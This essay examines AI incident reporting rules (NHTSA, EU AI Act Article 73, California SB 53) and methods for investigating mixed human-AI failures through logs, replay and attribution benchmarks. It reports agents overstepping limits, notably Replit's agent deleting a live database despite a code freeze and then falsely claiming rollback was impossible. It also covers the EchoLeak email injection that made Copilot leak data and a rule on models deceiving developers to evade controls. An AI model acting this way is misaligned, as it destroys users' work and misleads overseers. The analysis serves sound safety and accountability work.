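Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA sees the full text, can reject a request, and tells companies to mark only the passages they want to protect. But outsiders would need the narrative to learn what the driver and the system each did. The conditions can matter too, since a central question in the dispute over the Williston crash was whether Autopilot belonged on that kind of road.

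NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. This error is serious when a person and a system both failed, because the type of system determines whether a person was supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA is working with companies to correct the records. It has also changed its charts to show the system that was engaged instead of the system the car had, so a change in the totals around mid-2025 may not reflect any change on the road.

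These faults make the reports unsuitable for ranking carmakers, but they are still useful for finding crashes to investigate. More than half of the crashes in NHTSA's 2024 review of Autopilot came from these reports.

### "Directly or indirectly"

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

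The 15-day limit presses providers to report a suspected link between the AI system and the harm even if they are still investigating the cause, but it has no effect on a provider that has ruled out a link too readily. By definition, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that concludes the system played no part has no serious incident to become aware of.

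The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the causal link as a but-for test, meaning that without the incident or malfunction, the harm "in its concrete form would not have occurred". An indirect link is enough. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The physician's mistake doesn't break the link, so the test works for cases where both a person and an AI system failed.

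The next paragraph of the draft, however, excludes cases due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. Misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen still counts, but the draft does not explain how to tell an expected error from an unexpected one.

### A wrong label and a missed blood test

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by risk. The system labels a man with a serious infection "low risk". The doctor has blood results on screen that show the infection, but accepts the label without reading them and sends the man home, where he dies. The provider would have to work through four questions.

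| Question | Best answer | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Did a listed harm occur? | Yes, a death | None |
| Was there an incident or malfunction? | Yes; the Commission lists misclassification as an example | The provider may say that its stated accuracy allowed for some errors |
| Would the patient probably have lived if the label had been right? | Depends on what the doctor would have done and on the treatment | The provider has to estimate both |
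| Was the doctor's mistake an expected one? | Probably | The manual may have told doctors to check blood results |

Suppose a correct label would have had a 70 percent chance of leading the doctor to treat the patient, and treatment would have had a 60 percent chance of saving him. The chance that a correct label would have saved him is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The Commission's draft treats a link as sufficient if the patient would have been "reasonably likely" to escape harm or if this was "more probable" than not. At 42 percent, a provider could decide to report under the first wording and not to report under the second. The Act refers only to reasonable likelihood, which favours reporting.

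On the fourth question, the provider could write that the doctor ignored clear instructions and that nobody expected such carelessness. This argument would be weak because people often rely too much on automation, and the Act's own rules on human oversight mention that tendency. But the provider makes the judgment first, and an authority that never receives a report may have no occasion to challenge that judgment.

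If the system is a medical device, as much diagnostic software is, its provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The law on medical devices governs reports of physical harm, including the death. The Commission's example of a misread medical image would therefore often fall under that law instead. The medical device law deals better with mixed failures in one respect, because its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". If the screen design made the blood results easy to overlook, the doctor's error would be part of the incident and wouldn't be a reason not to report it.

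Article 73 also protects the evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft applies this to software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data. The rule is valuable, but only if the system kept useful logs.

### The dates now in force

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the starting date of Article 73.

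| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 73, along with most of the rest of the Act |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement |
| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

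Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not yet apply. So providers will probably have little to report under it until December 2027.

Many systems may remain exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A risk-sorting tool that reaches the market in 2027 and is used by a private hospital could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for years.

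The amendment also means that a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. The Commission had not published its final Article 73 guidance by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it could still explain which user errors count as unexpected.

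### General-purpose models and state laws

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office under a separate duty. The Commission published a code of practice for such models in July 2025 and a reporting template that November. Companies that sign the code agree to provide the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. The chain of events is better suited to a mixed failure because it can include the model's output, the person's decision to act on it and the missing check between them. The company writes the root cause analysis itself, and being asked for a "root cause" encourages it to choose one of these.

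It is already unclear which incidents this duty covers. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI submitted. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argued that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents might not be. In late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

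California's SB 53 is aimed at much rarer events. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
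- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final amended version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

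Most of the mixed failures discussed so far would fall outside both laws. If a patient dies because a doctor trusted a chatbot's wrong answer, the case involves no stolen model, loss of control or catastrophe. The rule on deception is more useful for learning, because a developer must report the model's behaviour before anyone is harmed. But the rule applies only if the developer judges that the behaviour materially increased the risk.

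### What each trigger encourages

A provider that must find a causal link before it reports has an incentive to attribute the incident to user error, because a report can lead to an investigation and an order to fix the product, while a decision not to report usually attracts no attention. Amazon described the Kiro outage as "user error", although both a person and the AI system had failed. Under Article 73, a provider that reached the same conclusion might not have to publish or file anything.

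The missing reports would disproportionately concern mixed failures. Suppose AI systems contribute to 100 deaths, 40 by themselves and 60 in mixed failures, and providers classify half of the mixed failures as unexpected user error and don't report them. Authorities would receive 70 reports, and mixed failures would make up 43 percent of them instead of 60 percent. The authorities would then underestimate how often people fail to catch a system's mistakes, although the Act relies on human oversight to catch them.

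NHTSA's trigger has the opposite fault, since it brings in irrelevant reports. If automation mattered in only 100 of 1,000 reported crashes, reviewing the other 900 reports at two hours each would take one employee about a working year. I think this is worth the extra work, because an agency can discard a report it doesn't need but can't examine one it never received.

But the trigger would be hard to extend to all AI. A crash has a definite time, and a car can record whether its automation was on. A biased hiring tool may cause harm over months, and people use chatbots so widely that a rule covering every harm that followed their use would overwhelm any regulator. The Commission reasonably warns against a flow of reports that need no action. A narrower rule could work for particular uses. For example, a hospital could report every unexpected death that occurs within 24 hours of an AI risk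 assessment, and an authority could decide which deaths the system had influenced.

### Confidential reports

Neither trigger brings in much information from the people who operate the systems. Aviation has a separate channel for them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. NASA can guarantee reporters' anonymity and offer them some protection from liability, so a pilot can admit a mistake with less fear of punishment.

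When a person and an AI system both failed, confidential reports can provide information that is hard to get any other way. A log can show that a nurse dismissed an alert, but only the nurse can explain that the previous 50 had all been false. Confidential reports can also describe near misses, and studying mistakes that did not end badly would reduce the effect of hindsight. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses with AI.

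One objection to voluntary reporting is that people report unevenly, so nobody can calculate from their reports how often something happens. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Aviation has done better in at least one area. Wei and Heim (2025), in a longer version of their paper, cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent, which supports collecting accounts from several sources. But few people fear blame for hitting a bird, so the reporting rate for people's own mistakes is probably lower.

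Anonymity may also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, while only a handful of engineers may know about a particular agent inside one company. Victims' families may reasonably object to protecting someone who broke a safety rule. Wei and Heim conclude that learning and accountability often require opposite designs, and that governments may need a separate system for each. That seems right to me, and I think a confidential channel should supplement mandatory reports without excusing the company from its own duty to report.

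### An investigation board for AI

Dixon and Frase proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency that would investigate significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. The obvious model is the NTSB. Wei and Heim note that it has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations, which makes companies more willing to cooperate because they gain access to information about the accident. Regulators have some reason not to look for incidents that might embarrass them, but such a board could criticise them, as the NTSB has criticised NHTSA.

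Making an AI board independent would not settle which causes it should name, as the dispute over the NTSB's Tempe finding showed. The board could avoid such disputes by publishing every but-for cause it found instead of issuing a single official finding.

Expertise is a harder problem, because the NTSB investigates transport, while an AI board might have to understand hospital triage one month and cloud computing the next. Small teams of AI specialists inside existing agencies could be more practical, though they would be less independent of the regulators beside them. A central board could lend specialists to those agencies and lead an investigation itself when the regulator's own conduct was in question. The board would need legal power to obtain logs and models, since its findings would otherwise depend on what companies chose to provide. Even with that power, a civilian board might get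 no access to a military case like Minab.

The Tempe investigation took twenty months, so a board could examine only a small fraction of AI incidents as thoroughly. The patient-safety experiment suggests it would probably choose the deadliest. But a near miss can have the same causes as a death, so the board could reserve some investigations for cases drawn at random from mandatory and confidential reports, including cases in which nobody was hurt.

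## Finding causes from an AI agent's records and by rerunning it

An investigation board with the power to obtain logs and models would still need to know which ones to request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what to request for AI agents, which work through tools such as browsers and databases. With some of these records, investigators can also put the agent back in the same situation and see whether it fails again, which nobody could do with Vasquez or the crew of Flight 302.

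### Three kinds of cause and three kinds of record

The framework sorts causes into three domains. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a misleading web page or more access than the task requires. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, making a decision or carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people. They treat these errors as the last step in a causal chain that starts with system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds that the agent misunderstood a request still has to find what led to the misunderstanding.

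| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: prompts, tool calls, replies, written reasoning | Which command ran, and what information the agent had | Why the model produced that command |
| System details: model version, settings, standing instructions, recent changes | Which agent to rerun, and whether a change came shortly before the failure | Whether that change caused it |
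| Tool information: access rights, errors, the tool's state before and after | Whether anything would have refused the command | Who decided to grant the access, and why |

Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell why an agent failed, as happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had recognized the difference and followed the hidden ones anyway.

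The framework covers the user's prompt and the access the user granted, but it has no category for a person who approved a bad action or failed to check one. HFACS has the opposite problem, with five categories for an operator's errors and violations but only one for the design of equipment. An investigator would need both lists when a person and an AI system both failed.

### The Replit deletion

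In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, and the agent was under written directions, kept in a file, not to make any more changes without explicit permission. The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this and called it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025).

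When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", Tom's Hardware reported. It also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Some of the agent's account can be checked against a log, which software writes as each command runs. Analytics India Magazine reported the agent's explanation that it had seen an empty database and assumed its command would be safe. A log would show whether a query had come back empty, but it could not confirm that the agent had panicked. The claim that the changes could not be rolled back was false, yet the magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", apparently treating the agent's answers as logs.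 California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also repeated that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, though it quoted Masad as saying the company had backups.

A model answers a question about its own past action much as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation. It can reread the transcript, but the transcript does not contain the computation that led to the command. If an angry user asks why it deleted his data, it is likely to apologize and mention panic, whatever the cause was. Tom's Hardware wrote that Replit's agent had apparently tried to cover up its actions. Fortune reported a more ordinary possibility, that the agent did not know about the recovery options. An investigator could test this second possibility by asking the agent the same question many times, with and without Replit's rollback instructions in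 the conversation.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A model's answer can also leave out information present in its internal activity. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models could find the mistake in short transcripts of other agents' work. One model named the right step at most 14 percent of the time, while a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity found it 48 percent of the time. Part of that advantage comes from training the classifier on labelled examples. The models were also judging other agents' work, not their own, so the result is only indirect evidence about confessions.

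Masad's remedies did not depend on the agent's confession. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback and built a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent's reasons. It is debatable whether Lemkin also failed. He relied on a written instruction to restrain software that could violate it, but Replit had designed the product that way.

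In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while people online blamed Crane. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported the agent's apology and described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, although Anysphere makes it. A researcher who used that article to count incidents by developer would record the wrong developer.

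In September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, led with the agent's apology. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gave a mechanical cause. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so deleting the contents of the apparent folder can delete the real files. If that explanation is right, engineers can fix the problem by stopping the deletion command from following links, which they could not have learned from the apology.

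### A rerun, step by step

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. It has four steps:

1. Restore a copy of the files, database, conversation and settings from before the failure, cut off from any live system.
2. Run the agent many times with nothing changed. Models choose their words partly at random, so one state can lead to different actions.
3. Change one factor and run the agent the same number of times.
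4. Compare how often the failure happens.

Suppose a company told an AI agent to "clean up the test data" and the agent deleted the company's live customer database. Investigators rerun the agent 50 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Deletions in 50 runs | Rate | Plausible range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As configured | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Narrower permissions | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
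| Another model | 38 | 76% | 63–86% |
| Clearer instruction | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |

The unchanged runs show that the deletion was likely but not inevitable. They also help check whether investigators restored the original conditions. If the database had survived all 50 runs, investigators would have had reason to suspect that their copy lacked something the original had.

The deletion would not have happened without the broad permission, so the permission was a but-for cause. If the narrower role blocks every deletion, the rerun is bound to show this, so investigators should also count how often the agent tried to delete something. An agent that tried 40 times and was blocked each time is still dangerous if someone gives it wider access.

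The vague instruction mattered in most runs, but a clearer one is a poor safeguard by itself, because one run in ten still ended in a deletion. The investigators also wrote the clearer version knowing what had gone wrong. It may not prevent other accidents, so they should test it on other tasks too.

The other model did four points better than the original, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so it could be 12 points worse or 20 points better. At most, the runs show that switching to this model would not have helped much. They do not rule out the original model as a cause, because both models may tend to delete things before asking. To learn whether using an AI made a difference, investigators would have to give engineers the same job and permission. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage lacks that comparison.

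The narrower permission lowers the rate from 80% to zero, and the clearer instruction lowers it to 10%. These reductions of 80 and 70 points add up to more than the original 80, so, like the other measures of causal strength, they are not shares of the blame. Either change would probably have saved the company's database, but only the narrower permission is dependable.

Investigators also have to choose where to restart the agent. If they restart it just before the deletion command, after it has decided that the customer records are test data, a new instruction may come too late to matter. To test the effect of the original wording, they have to restart from a point before the agent read it.

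The unchanged runs should be restored and continued in the same way as the changed ones. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs of a simulated shop's office agents at a random step and repeated the agent's original action. About 28 percent of these runs then succeeded, although nobody had corrected anything. Without that comparison, an investigator would credit a repair with successes that would have happened anyway.

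### What a rerun leaves out

A restored copy of a saved state can appear identical to the original and still run differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and checked that each copy matched the original. The restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. Five copies of each state still agreed with one another every time, because they all lacked a record of the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

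The test used a fixed script instead of a model, and the task ended the same way in every case, so it does not show how often such gaps would change a finding of cause. It does show that reruns can match each other without reproducing the original run, so investigators need to compare a rerun with the original log before they change anything.

Some runs cannot be restored. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) could exactly reconstruct 70 of 94 coding runs, and dropped the rest because their programs printed values that changed each time. Outside a laboratory, a web page may have changed since the accident. A company may also have withdrawn the model, and a rerun with its successor would test a different model.

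Investigators cannot rerun the person in a mixed failure, because that person now knows what happened. They can replay what the person typed, but once the agent does something different, the person would have replied differently. Scripting a refusal at the approval step would show that a refusal could have saved the database, but not whether this person, at that hour and with that screen, would have noticed a reason to refuse.

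Other people could take the operator's place, which would show how operators usually behave in that position. A model could play the part more cheaply, but the choice of model can affect the result. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that used the text of customer-service runs to identify failed ones. When they changed the model that played the customer, the detector's score fell from 0.81 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

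### Asking a model to find the mistake

Hundreds of reruns cost money, so developers often give a transcript to a model and ask it where the agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first well-known test of how well models do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. The test for a decisive error is a but-for test: correcting the error would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is treated as decisive.

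Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures from transcripts, without rerunning the tasks. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time.

Newer models do better. Zheng and colleagues gave Who&When transcripts to several models released in 2026. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 longer failures, in which the decisive step typically came 48 steps before the end. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a test with complete logs and systems that can be rerun.

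| Test | Best score for agent or role | Best score for step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short transcripts, 2026 | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When, long transcripts, 2026 | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |
| LongRCA Bench | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The scores for long Who&When transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, so Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 28 of them. If so, one answer changes a score by almost four percentage points.

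Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on which records help. When they removed the agents' inputs and the details of the system, leaving only what the agents had written, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30 to 17 percent. Reruns raised it from 30 to 33 percent, a smaller gain than keeping full logs gave. Experts who labelled the failures independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, and the second figure is below Krippendorff's lower threshold for reliability.

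The two tests also use different rules for deciding which error caused a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Who&When's rule, the cause is the invention, because it came first. Under TraceElephant's, it is the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the checker had been a person, the fault would fall on the AI under the first rule and on the person under the second, although neither test includes cases where a person could be at fault. A model can score well on either test by matching its rule, without finding out anything more about the failure.

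Shen and colleagues tested whether the steps labeled as mistakes caused the failures. They restarted 47 failed coding runs from many points, about 331 times per failure, and measured how the agent's chance of success changed from step to step. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, had read the same runs and named the first mistake in each. The chance of success did not drop at 66 percent of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but there was still no drop at five of the ten steps tested from that annotator's labels. An early mistake may be real but one that the agent would usually have recovered from.

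High scores can also come from quirks in how researchers built a test. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the tests they examined. In their own collection, only 66 of 596 failures had a step that replay could confirm as decisive, because most of the agents had given up while the goal was still in reach. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a test whose makers had planted the errors. In one set of runs, a word-based classifier found every planted error even though it looked at each step in isolation.

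Canale and Soulis score models without using labels. Each model reads a failed run, picks one step and supplies one replacement action. Its score is how much that action raises the agent's success rate over the rate with the original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at 51 points, though the differences between models were small enough to be chance. For five of the 62 failures, no replacement action ever worked.

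In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five reruns. A single agent's failure can evidently be repaired at either of two steps, nine steps apart, so requiring one decisive step is as artificial here as requiring one probable cause in Tempe.

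At least one model did better when it knew how a run had ended. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it read finished runs and knew they had failed, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs unfold and could step in once. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference. An investigator who easily finds a mistake in a transcript should not assume that a supervisor could have caught it live.

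### Asking why each decision seemed reasonable

Replay can only test factors that somebody has thought of. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), developed by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding them. An analyst maps the "controllers", Leveson's term for everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from equipment and operators to managers and regulators. For each one, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for problems between controllers, such as a warning that never reached the person who needed it.

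For the Replit deletion, a CAST analyst would ask why Lemkin expected a written freeze to hold, what the product had led him to believe about it, and why Replit's engineers had let an agent in development reach live data. Accident investigators already reconstruct the operator's view, but that answers only the questions about Lemkin. A CAST analyst also asks why the system's designers thought their decisions were reasonable, which would otherwise go unexamined. For the agent, investigators have to ask instead what in its instructions and data made the deletion likely, which they can test by replay.

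There is little evidence that CAST makes analysts agree. It has no fixed list of causes, so different analysts may produce different charts, which is also a concern with AcciMap. Two teams could also give different but equally sensible accounts of why an engineer made a choice years earlier. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same file and comparing their factors and recommendations. CAST does remove one source of disagreement, because it does not ask analysts to name a main cause.

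### The minimum record

An organisation that wants to be able to analyse a mixed failure needs to keep records of both the agent and the person.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Timed log of every input, output, tool call and reply, including refused actions | Establish what the agent did and what information it had |
| Exact versions and settings of the model, its instructions and its scaffolding | Rerun the same agent |
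| Snapshot from before the failure, including the position of any random-number generator | Restore the same situation |
| Permissions and approval rules, as intended and as they actually were | Test whether access made the harm possible |
| What the person's screen showed, when each alert or request arrived and how the person responded | Judge whether the person had a real chance to step in |
| The person's duties, workload and own account of events | Explain why the response seemed reasonable |
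| Logs of similar jobs that ended well | Show what people and agents normally do |

Investigators should file the agent's explanation separately from the log, as a statement made after the event. The person should give their own account before reading the agent's explanation, since a fluent confession could easily change what they remember.

These records hold private data, and companies have good reasons to delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The framework suggests keeping logs longer when agents handle money or use people's accounts. Otherwise, if an agent deletes data and nobody notices for six weeks, there might be no records left to examine.

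Repairs can also destroy evidence. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback feature reverses both database changes and the "AI conversation context". Someone using it to recover lost data could therefore erase the conversation that led to the loss, so someone has to copy that conversation before the rollback.
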